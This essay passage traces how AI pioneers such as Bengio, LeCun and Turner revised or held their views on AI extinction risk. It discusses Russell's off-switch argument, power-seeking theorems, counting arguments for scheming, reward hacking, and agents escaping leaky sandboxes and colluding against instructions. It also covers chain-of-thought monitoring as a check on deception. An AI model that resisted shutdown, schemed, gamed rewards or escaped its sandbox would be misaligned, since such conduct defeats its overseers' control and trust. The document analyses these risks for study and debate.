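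That July, the foundation Open Philanthropy announced a $2.4 million grant for AI safety research at his institute. In *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), the foundation allotted $1.6 million of it to Bengio and his collaborators, because he had said they could make good use of $400,000 a year for four years. It also found "significant overlap" between his view of AI safety and its own. In the forum thread *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a commenter who had found Bengio "pretty dismissive" three years earlier called this "a pretty large change of mind". Another credited Bengio's student David Krueger with getting him more interested.

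Bengio did not mention the conference or the grant in his 2023 essay, though he thanked Krueger at the end. He wrote that he had thought it good that "some people" studied AI safety while he continued his own work, but by 2017 his own group was also studying it, at least nominally.

Yet in the 2018 interview he said of superintelligent AI, "I'm not concerned about these things," and called the scenario "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He thought such fears drew attention away from autonomous weapons, political advertising and biased data. He may have considered the research worth funding without being worried about the danger, or he may have put the subject out of his mind again. Either way, neither Asilomar nor the grant changed his mind as ChatGPT later did.

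He was also too hard on himself when he wrote in the essay that he had looked the other way on possible misuse. Misuse was the danger he named to Knight in 2016, to Conn in 2017, to Ford in 2018, and to the journal Nature in an interview reported by Common Dreams (2019).

### The 2019 debate

The best evidence of what Bengio thought about loss of control before 2023 is a Facebook argument from around the start of October 2019, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The Next Web covered it on 10 October in *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019). LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published an article arguing that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. Russell replied that a machine can become dangerous without such a drive.

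His example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *q*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *q* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is better whenever *q* is above zero, even though nobody programmed the robot to preserve itself.

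LeCun answered, in effect, that only a fool would leave out a safeguard. If the designer adds a penalty *c* for pressing the button, pressing yields 1 − *c*, and the robot will leave the person alone as long as *c* is larger than *q*. The penalty works for this button but doesn't cover a second way of avoiding the off switch, and Russell's broader worry was about harms that the designer had not thought to include.

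Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell, then summarised both sides. He thought the main question was whether people could handle misaligned values. He wrote that it was "not clear we can for sure", but that it seemed reasonable to think they would be able to in future. He also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not take that risk with humanity's existence. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, so two people could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether it was tolerable.

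Bengio partly agreed with each side. He liked Russell's proposal that an AI should be uncertain about what might hurt people and therefore avoid risky actions. He agreed with LeCun that the issue was quite different from Terminator scenarios in the media. He could not "completely deny" that AI might one day defeat attempts to give it safe objectives, but he said such machines were "not for tomorrow". He also worried that a greedy person might release a dangerous AI.

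In 2019 Bengio already held most of the premises of his later warnings. He thought that nobody knew how to guarantee control of AI, but that researchers would probably find out in time. In 2023 he still thought that nobody knew how, but that researchers might have only five years to find out. His estimate of the conditional risk appears to have risen mainly because his timeline had shortened.

His tolerance for risk also changed. In 2024 he wrote that outcomes such as extinction deserved special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". He had adopted the position he attributed to Russell five years earlier.

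### Two accounts of one change

In October 2026 Bengio (2026) published an open letter in Transformer, an AI news publication, to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had minimised his colleagues' arguments because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He said he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning, believing what I needed to believe" in order to keep doing work he loved. When ChatGPT came out, "the cognitive dissonance became too much", and he felt he had no choice.

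The 2023 essay describes a gradual change, with no such moment. Bengio looks for failures, spends a month or two being won over, and then "slowly" shifts his views as he reads and signs public letters. The dates fit this version better, since about four months passed between ChatGPT's release and his first public step.

He had already told the story more dramatically in January 2026. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him on what psychologists call "motivated cognition", in which people suppress thoughts that threaten their self-image. He said he had experienced his own research this way until "it kind of exploded in my face thinking about my children". The essay hints at this explanation when he describes the pain of questioning one's own work and mentions a grandchild, then 20 months old. But he also writes that he "believed the arguments" usually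 given for discounting the risk.

The two accounts aren't strictly contradictory, since he could have believed his own reassurances partly because he wanted to, but they affect what his reversal is evidence of. If he had weighed the evidence honestly and ChatGPT proved him wrong, his reversal is expert evidence that progress was much faster than the field's experience had suggested. If he had been avoiding an uncomfortable conclusion, his reassurances in 2016 and 2018 never deserved much weight, and the timing of his change is better evidence about his own limits than about ChatGPT.

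The interviews from before 2023 support the first reading for his change of timeline, because he had stated specific expectations that the new systems proved wrong. The second reading is more plausible for his change of view on loss of control, because he had known Russell's argument since at least 2019, and ChatGPT made it more urgent but added little else.

His account of his own motives isn't conclusive. People have limited insight into why they believed something years ago, and in 2026 he had a reason to tell the story. He was asking employees of AI companies to question whether they believed what suited them, and admitting that he had done so himself made the request more persuasive. The admission is unflattering, which makes it somewhat more credible. But for the order of events, the essay written within months of them is a better source, and statements from before ChatGPT are better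 still.

### The arguments of 2024

Bengio's position hardened as he answered objections. In July 2024, while chairing an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, he posted *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. His central claim was that nobody knew how to make a superhuman AI behave as intended, so people who saw nothing to worry about needed very strong evidence, which he found they rarely had.

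Some of his replies went beyond what he had said in 2019. He told those who thought AI would stall short of superintelligence that it didn't need to match every human ability. A model as good as the best AI researchers would be enough to start something like Good's intelligence explosion, because a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once.

He also explained why adding safeguards might not be enough. Suppose developers give an AI a main goal *G* and a safety specification *S* in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve *G* under every reading of *S*, the two don't conflict. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find a reading that fits the wording of *S* but not its intent, as clever tax lawyers do with tax law. A more intelligent system would presumably find more of these loopholes.

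Other critics compared the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should decide what we do. Bengio replied that the chance wasn't tiny, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability to extinction-level harm. That answers the comparison, but the figure is uncertain because it came from AI researchers, who, by his account in the same post, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away.

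### LawZero and AI without goals

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI meant to be safe by design. It had raised $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy. He said he created it in response to evidence of deception, cheating and self-preservation in current models (Fortune, 2025).

LawZero's main project is what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Most companies train their models to achieve outcomes, including satisfying users. LawZero wants to train a system only to understand the world and give honest probabilities for how things will turn out. Such a system would have no goals of its own and would not try to please anyone. If the coffee robot is dangerous because its goal is to deliver the coffee, this system would have no reason to press the button.

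The Scientist AI could help scientists directly and could also supervise AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and separate software would block the action if that probability was too high.

In 2023 Bengio warned that anyone could easily turn a dialogue system into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. The same seems true of an honest predictor, because a user can ask which action would most probably achieve some aim, carry out the answer and ask again. The goal would then be the user's rather than the AI's, which helps against hidden goals but not against misuse. Bengio told Goldman that the method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands, and said the organisation's board existed partly to prevent this.

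He also told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no idea how to fix the problem, but he was now "very confident" that AI without hidden goals was possible. The Singju Post (2026) describes a similar move from deep anxiety to a more optimistic approach in its introduction to a February interview. The change is well attested, but it came from theoretical work at LawZero, not from a finished system. His estimate, like his 2023 timeline, rested heavily on the promise of his own research.

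### Alarm and confidence in 2026

His optimism did not extend to the AI that companies were building. In October 2025, during the year in which he said his hopes had grown, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported his warning about machines with "preservation goals". When the second edition of the international safety report came out in 2026, he told Transformer (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

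These positions are consistent, because conditional risk depends on which kind of AI people build. Let *a* be the chance that a safe design is ready and widely adopted in time:

conditional risk = *a* × (risk with the safe design) + (1 − *a*) × (risk with current designs)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the safe design carries a risk of 2%, current designs carry a risk of 30%, and *a* is 10%, which makes the total about 27%. If new incidents then raise the risk of current designs to 40%, but progress on the safe design raises *a* to 50%, the total falls to 21%. A person could therefore reasonably become more hopeful overall while growing more frightened of today's systems.

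The value of *a* depends on whether Scientist AI works, whether LawZero can finish it before competitors' agents become too powerful, and whether companies will want it despite commercial pressure to build agents that Bengio himself describes as "irresistible". LawZero's prospects improved in September 2026, when Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026). Soltys (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money would pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

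Three weeks later, in the open letter, Bengio wrote that AI agents were colluding against explicit instructions, that neither the United States nor China was prepared to build AI safely, and that he didn't expect sufficient regulation in time. He also wrote, "I have never been more confident that we are on a path" to AI under human control. He said LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people. The letter was partly a recruitment appeal, so there is some reason to discount his confidence, although he had said much the same to Goldman in January.

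His recommendations have grown more demanding. In 2023 he asked for a six-month pause and for governments to register companies that build powerful AI. In 2026 he asked employees who put safety first to leave those companies. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. This is a serious objection to his advice, because the staff who remained would probably be those least worried about safety. He answered that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to shipping the next model.

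## Why did other pioneers not change?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has worked on AI for over 40 years, and saw the same models that alarmed them. He stayed calm because, after seeing GPT-4, he still did not believe human-level AI was close, and he had never doubted that people could control it. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

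LeCun built an early convolutional network, a kind of neural network that looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. He spent 12 years at Meta before founding AMI Labs in Paris, which is developing an alternative to language models. He now gains if language models turn out to be a dead end, but his opinion of them can't have come from that incentive, because he already held it at Meta, which was building its own.

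His argument has three premises. The first is that language models will not lead to human-level AI, because they lack a model of the physical world and cannot plan. The second is that engineers can build later systems around objectives and guardrails. The third is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.

### Language models and the physical world

LeCun uses "world model" to mean a system's internal way of predicting what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. A person, for example, can foresee that a cup will fall if pushed off a table, without having to push it. LeCun thinks text contains too little about the physical world for a language model to learn to make such predictions. "We’re never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs," he said at Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *Yann LeCun* (2025), from the podcast The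 Information Bottleneck, summarises his view that the hardest problem in AI is to reach the intelligence of a dog.

His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder *s*, turns a stretch of video *x* into a list of numbers. Another, the predictor *P*, takes that list and an action *a*, and guesses the encoding of the next stretch of video, *y*. Training reduces the error:

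*E* = ‖*P*(*s*(*x*), *a*) − *s*(*y*)‖²

Since the error is measured between encodings, not pixels, the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. An encoder that gave all videos the same encoding would have no error but would be useless, so training also has to keep the encodings different.

The best evidence against this premise is what language models have done without any such design. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the result as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A system that could not plan seems unlikely to have contributed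 much to an argument of that length.

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months, and that a true human-level AI would not have needed him. This is a fair objection to the claim that the proof shows human-level AI has arrived, but it gives weaker support to the claim that language models cannot plan at all. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

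Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because its rules are exact and a proof checker shows at once whether a step is valid. A robot in a kitchen has no such checker. The proof therefore leaves open LeCun's narrower claim that language models understand the physical world poorly. But the danger may not depend on that understanding. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need it, and Bengio's shortcut to superintelligence requires only an AI as good as the best AI researchers, who work mostly with mathematics and code.

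LeCun also appeals to history, telling Brown University (2026) that in 70 years AI had "always been much harder than we thought". That was true for most of the period, but recent advances such as ChatGPT came sooner than expected.

### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun's second premise is about the machines he expects to replace language models. When Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts in August 2025, LeCun replied that the idea was a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". The Decoder lists the guardrails he had in mind, from broad ones such as subservience to humans and empathy to specific ones such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

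In such a system, the world model predicts the states *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ that a sequence of actions would lead to. The system then searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost:

total cost = *C*(*s*ₙ) + *G*(*s*₁) + *G*(*s*₂) + … + *G*(*s*ₙ)

Here *C* measures how far the final state is from completing the task, and *G* is a large penalty for any state that breaks a guardrail. Before moving, a robot cook would reject a plan that brought the knife close to someone's face. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls this safety "by design" and contrasts it with fine-tuning, the extra training that makes a language model less likely to misbehave.

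Checking plans in advance is an advantage, but the search can still find harmful plans that the check misses. If *G* wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000 and the system searches through a million harmful plans, about 100 will pass. If harmful plans are often shortcuts to the goal, the best-scoring plan overall may well be one of those 100, and a more powerful search will find more of them.

Bengio raised a version of this problem in the 2019 Facebook argument. LeCun had suggested that if people could build an AI clever enough to defeat its safeguards, they could build an equally clever one to set its objectives. He compared this second AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which tries to spot fake images made by another network, the generator. Bengio pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased. A generator trained against a fixed discriminator ends up producing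 a single kind of image that happens to get past it, and a fixed guardrail might fail in the same way.

LeCun allowed that the first guardrails might be imperfect. Early jetliners lost wings, he said, and engineers would correct objectives as problems appeared. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell replies that this "makes my point for me". Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, which, in Russell's paraphrase, LeCun had said only the "extremely stupid" would do.

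Facebook could still change the objective, so the example supports both of them. Correcting mistakes works as long as the first serious one is survivable and the system doesn't prevent the correction. As a last resort, LeCun proposed a specialised machine built only to neutralise a rogue one. He said the specialised machine would "win every time" if the two had similar computing power. Bengio has since answered that this depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and that a secretly developed biological weapon could give the attacker a decisive advantage.

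The incidents of 2026 weakened this premise in another way. In 2019 LeCun compared an AI without safeguards to a car without brakes and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Seven years later he told Forlini that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had been in sandboxes (isolated test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He is probably right that the attack was preventable. But his earlier confidence depended on competent engineers, and he now says some leading companies lack such engineers.

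### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The third premise is the oldest. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the article that set off the Facebook argument, LeCun and Zador argue that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others.

The premise is literally correct, and Russell accepts it. His coffee robot disables the person with "no hatred, no desire for power". Hinton makes the same point in Rothman (2023), *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, where he calls getting more control a "very general subgoal". The two sides disagree about whether useful subgoals can be as dangerous as instincts.

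LeCun gave two reasons for thinking that subgoals such as self-preservation are less dangerous than built-in objectives. The first was that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. This works for tasks with a clear end, but another participant in the debate had already given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which is never finished. The second was that subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do. He cited orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, and don't seek to dominate. But an orangutan has little to gain from ruling other orangutans, so the example may only show that animals don't pursue power when it is of no use to them.

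Zador added that killing people would be a risky and unnatural way to protect a supply of coffee, and that a robot powerful enough to do it could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he was also trying to avoid a machine nobody can switch off. The word "dominate" can obscure this risk. A system can take control away from people without harming or ruling anyone, and that would be enough to make its later mistakes permanent.

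The Hugging Face attack fits Russell's description better than it fits an instinct for domination, because the agents were pursuing test scores. LeCun agrees that they were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do". He is reassured that they had no will of their own, but Russell's robot was also doing what its designer had asked.

### How the laureates explain one another

LeCun thinks people fear an AI takeover because they imagine machines to be like themselves. In 2023, soon after Hinton left Google, Digital Trends quoted him calling this fear "a projection of human nature on machines". In an interview reported by TechSpot, he said people also overrate language models because they are used to thinking that anyone who handles language well must be clever. He said language models prove that "you can manipulate language and not be smart".

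This second explanation fits what Hinton said about himself. Fortune (2023) quoted him in May as having "suddenly switched" his view on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and he thought it was already very close. PaLM's ability to explain a joke had helped persuade him. But fluency was only part of his reason, since his argument about copies that share what they learn would also apply to a network that produced no language.

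Bengio calls LeCun a friend and has debated him many times. He considers the question of "true" intelligence a distraction, because what matters is what a system can achieve. He conceded in 2024 that language models planned worse than people, but noted that the program AlphaGo already planned better than people in the narrow domain of the board game Go. In his view, the missing breakthrough was combining that kind of planning with language models. He answers the charge of projecting human instincts onto AI by saying that future AI won't necessarily share those instincts, including the ones that make people kind.

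LeCun gives a harsher account of other people in AI safety. He told Forlini that many of them have "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has paid a lot of attention to AI risk. He said its followers in AI labs suffer from "paranoia". That account does not explain Bengio's change very well. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, began supporting his group in 2017, and a year later he was still calling superintelligent AI science fiction.

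### What LeCun has conceded

LeCun has changed his view a little on what language models can do, but not on the danger. In 2024 he said they lacked reasoning and planning, and that talk of a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." In 2026, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he granted that language models were superhuman at translation and some coding, but said they were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that current AI only replays what people already know, "except for mathematics and software development", according to a translated report from the Korean news site iNews24. Those are large exceptions, and he made them more than five weeks before the Riemann hypothesis was proved.

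In the same appearance, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building a jet. He said progress would come gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful AI could appear suddenly. In May, he had called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" because they were making some teenagers depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

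LeCun's timeline may have shortened without his saying so. In 2019 he told Bengio that until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous intelligent machines, their argument about control was "arguing about the sex of angels". In April 2026 he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level AI. He also thinks AMI Labs is working on the right design, so by his own standard the argument about control is no longer premature.

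LeCun has made at least one prediction that will soon be easy to check. In a May 2026 interview with Unsupervised Learning, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, he said he expects the industry to recognise by early 2027 that it needs a different approach.

### Builders who were never worried, and researchers who always were

Other builders reacted to GPT-4 as LeCun did. As a 20-year-old intern at Google, Aidan Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the design of today's language models. He now runs the AI company Cohere, in which Hinton invested. In May 2023, Gomez told the Associated Press that the alarm relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning", Fortune reported.

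Andrew Ng is a more informative case. He co-founded Google's deep learning group, Google Brain, and in 2015 compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In June 2023 he discussed the risks with Hinton and reported afterwards that they both thought AI models understood the world. Ng shared one of the beliefs that had alarmed Hinton, yet he remained unworried. That December he wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that he had given GPT-4 an imaginary function for starting a nuclear war and told it to reduce carbon emissions. However he phrased the request, GPT-4 never used the function and chose options such as a publicity campaign instead. The test is mildly reassuring about crude misunderstandings, but nuclear war is a harm that any safety training would cover, and Bengio worries about loopholes nobody has thought of.

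Russell reached the opposite conclusion from Ng, though he did not expect AI to arrive soon. He co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and told LeCun in 2019 that the problem was the approach it teaches, in which a machine pursues a fixed and known objective. "We need to change the way we do AI," he wrote. In *Human Compatible*, published the same year, he gave a rough timeline of about 80 years, which he said was more conservative than the typical AI researcher's.

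Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had a short timeline and was worried from the start. In *Q&A with Shane Legg on risks from AI*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI "my number 1 risk for this century". He had much less reason than Hinton to change his mind after GPT-4, because it was roughly what his forecast implied. He also kept building AI, as Hinton had in 2015 with similar doubts and a much longer timeline.

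### Distance and control

These cases suggest that the laureates' disagreement about how far off more intelligent machines are explains who changed in 2023, while their disagreement about how dangerous such machines would be explains most of the difference in how worried they are now. GPT-4 was evidence about how far off the machines are. It mattered greatly to Hinton, who already doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine, and to Bengio, who thought researchers would solve the problem if they had time. LeCun had no similar doubt that a shorter timeline could make more pressing. Neither did Ng, who was impressed by the models but not alarmed by them.

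The arithmetic points the same way. Suppose that a person like LeCun gives a 30% chance of superhuman AI by 2045 and a conditional risk of 0.1%, the level that Bengio guessed LeCun could live with. A person like Hinton gives 90% and 15%. (All the figures except the 0.1% are invented.)

| | Conditional risk 0.1% | Conditional risk 15% |
|---|---|---|
| **30% chance of superhuman AI** | 0.03% | 4.5% |
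| **90% chance of superhuman AI** | 0.09% | 13.5% |

Conditional risk accounts for more of the difference between the two people's estimates than timelines do. Adopting the shorter timeline only triples the first person's estimate, whereas adopting the higher conditional risk multiplies it by 150. The exact ratio depends on the figures, but a 30% chance can only grow about threefold before reaching 100%, while conditional risks can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

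In LeCun's case, though, the two are connected. He is confident about controlling objective-driven machines with guardrails, but in the May interview he called language models "intrinsically unsafe". In October he was more relaxed and said that fine-tuning could keep them from giving dangerous answers, but an agent can also do harm through its actions. If language models do reach human level, the first machines to get there will lack the design he bases his confidence on. So each new sign that he underestimated language models is also a reason for him to raise his estimate of the conditional risk.

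## Which alignment researchers became more optimistic, and why?

Alex Turner made the clearest turn towards optimism. In 2019 he published a theorem about why intelligent machines would tend to avoid shutdown, but in 2024 he disowned it as an argument for risk, having decided that it had almost no bearing on the AI that companies build. Lawrence Chan also lowered his estimate of the danger, within five and a half years of starting his doctorate. Rohin Shah and Jan Leike were already fairly hopeful and have stayed that way. All four had spent years immersed in the argument, unlike LeCun, but their careers were much shorter than Hinton's.

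### Turner's theorem

In the 2019 argument on Facebook, Russell held that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off, while LeCun thought this fear came from imagining machines as human. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute mathematically.

The researchers described an agent's world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They then asked what optimal policies have in common when the reward function could be anything.

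Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Turning left leads to permanent shutdown. Turning right leads to a junction from which it can reach any one of three end states, A, B or C, and stay there forever. The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the final state counts. If the rewards for the four end states come at random from the same continuous range, each state is equally likely to carry the highest one:

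P(best policy avoids shutdown) = P(highest reward is at A, B or C) = 3/4

The best policy usually turns right because shutdown is only one of the four outcomes, not because anything in this example rewards survival. With 99 other outcomes, it would avoid shutdown 99% of the time.

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the largest number in six of them, and turning right is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, there is a majority of this kind when one action leads to a copy of every final outcome available through the other, plus some extra ones.

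They also defined power as how well an agent can do from a given state, on average across reward functions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state gives. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes, so staying alive is better under most reward functions.

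The researchers concluded that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if they physically could. But the researchers noted that the proof covers only perfectly optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and that real trained systems are rarely optimal. They added that designers try to choose good reward functions, not arbitrary ones, and that nobody yet understood formally when an agent's pursuit of power would take power away from people.

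### Why Turner rejected it as an argument for risk

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train an agent by trial and error, as teaching the agent to maximise reward. The agents in the theorem do maximise reward. In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that trained networks generally won't, because reward is a tool of the training program and need not become the network's goal.

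In a simplified version of the usual method, the network takes action *a* in situation *s*, the training program gives the action a reward *R*, and each weight *w* changes as follows:

*w* → *w* + η · *R* · ∂ log π(*a*|*s*)/∂*w*

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the network gave the action, and η is again the step size. A high *R* makes the network more likely to do the same thing in similar situations, but the formula doesn't make *R* the network's aim. A robot rewarded for delivering coffee might end up pursuing deliveries, human approval or the number on the reward counter, and the formula doesn't determine which. So training may never produce the kind of agent the theorem describes.

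In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) went on to attack arguments that predict what an AI will be like by counting possibilities. His main target was the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its makers' aims while planning to gain power. The reasoning is that a schemer could have almost any hidden goal and still behave well in training, whereas an honest system needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, so there are more possible schemers than honest systems.

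Turner answered with an example about addition, drawing on work by two other critics, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. An enormous number of functions fit all 992 examples, but because there are 19,999 possible sums, a typical one gets only about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. If training picked among these functions at random, the network would memorise its examples and get almost every other problem wrong. Networks learn to add instead because training strongly favours some functions over others.

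The theorem is a proof about reward functions and doesn't contain this mistake. But using it to predict the behaviour of real AI requires the same kind of leap, from "most reward functions" to "probably this system". Turner applied the criticism to himself, writing that he was "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and had misdirected thousands of hours into theorems about power-seeking.

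He also criticised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had called reinforcement learning unpromising because it would tend to create systems that seek reward for its own sake. By 2024, reinforcement learning from human feedback was among the best tools available for making language models behave well.

He lowered his estimate of conditional risk because, in his view, arguments for danger had failed. He said he was not offering a positive argument that alignment is easy. Someone who had raised an estimate from 10% to 30% because of a bad argument should go back to 10%, not to zero.

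His conclusion was also narrower than the essay's title suggests. It concerned language models that learn to predict text and then receive light further training, not systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. Companies now do a lot of that training, so the essay covers a smaller share of AI than it did in 2024.

### The replies to Turner

In the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one critic objected that the people best known for counting arguments had never meant to count functions. One of those people, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions proves nothing. He said he had instead been counting settings of a network's weights, or computer programs, with shorter programs counting for more.

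Counting the possible settings of a model's weights is a better method, because many settings can compute the same function, and training is more likely to find a function that many settings produce. Turner replied that nobody understands the space of possible weights well enough to do this. If so, the argument gives little reason to predict scheming, though being unable to do the count isn't evidence against scheming either.

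Another critic distinguished networks that act on trained habits from systems that search for the best action each time they act, and expected most of the danger to come from systems that search. The theorem fits these systems much better because they maximise something, and they include the objective-driven machines that LeCun proposes. Turner's change of mind is therefore little reason to think that the design on which LeCun bases his confidence is safe.

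A third objection was that language models often cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing code that produces the expected test answers without doing the work. Researchers call this "reward hacking". Turner answered in a later essay that finding an unintended way to complete a task is different from valuing the reward itself. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic nudged its model Claude towards editing its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. On the same grounds, he rejected Bengio's claim that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition.

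The distinction is fair, though a model that deceives its users by cheating is a problem whatever it values. Turner also conceded in the later essay that in 2022 he had not considered that language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen an existing tendency to pursue it. He now considered reward-seeking more likely than before, but alignment as a whole far easier.

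### Turner in 2026

Turner became a research scientist at Google DeepMind and resigned in 2026, after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Turner (2026), *why i left google deepmind*, is mostly about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In 2024, he had already listed misuse by governments among the dangers he still took seriously.

In the same essay, he warns about scheming. He writes that one of the best ways to detect deception is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's staff can't do this inside a classified military data centre, and by default nobody there would be trained to do it. That would make it easier for a deceptive AI to cause a catastrophe.

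This fits poorly with his tone in 2024, when he wrote that removing the counting argument made scheming much less probable. But he also supported continued tests for scheming and firm action if anyone observed an AI seeking power on its own. Someone who thinks scheming is unlikely can still object when a company gives up its means of detecting it. He is less pessimistic about alignment than he was, but he is still worried about AI. He has said in a talk that he wishes the AI boom had never happened, because the world was safer without it.

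### Shah, Chan and Leike

Rohin Shah, a co-author of Turner's theorem, was optimistic before there were any impressive language models to base that on. In 2019, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, he told the research group AI Impacts that there was about a 90% chance that AI would turn out safe without extra intervention by people who shared his concerns. He expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to correct problems as they appeared.

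Shah's 90% chance of safety leaves a 10% chance of a worse outcome, which is the bottom of the range Hinton usually gives. Their estimates were similar, though not of quite the same thing, yet Shah was considered an optimist among alignment researchers and Hinton an alarmist among people who build AI.

Shah now heads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). In December 2025 he told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he still expected to notice problems in advance. Researchers can already work on supervising systems that outperform them and on understanding what happens inside networks, and can learn from their failures. He accepted that some risk remains when AI first becomes powerful enough to take over, because systems might behave differently then. Wiblin objected that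 success with current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones. Shah's position has changed so little that it hardly counts as a reversal.

Chan's change is larger and better documented. *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* lists his changes of mind since he began his doctorate in autumn 2018. In 2018 he would have given 2050 to 2060 as his median date for human-level AI, but by 2024 he thought it would probably arrive by 2035. His p(doom) nevertheless fell "substantially". A shorter timeline tends to raise p(doom), so his estimate of the conditional risk must have fallen more than enough to offset this.

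He became more optimistic partly for technical reasons. He had believed that human-level AI would require many key insights and that a sudden leap in ability would follow, but by the time he wrote, he expected it to take fewer insights and progress to be more incremental. Simple, obvious alignment methods that he had dismissed also worked much better than he expected. In addition, the number of full-time AI safety researchers had grown from perhaps 20 in 2018 to between 300 and 1,000, and he thought governments might slow AI development considerably.

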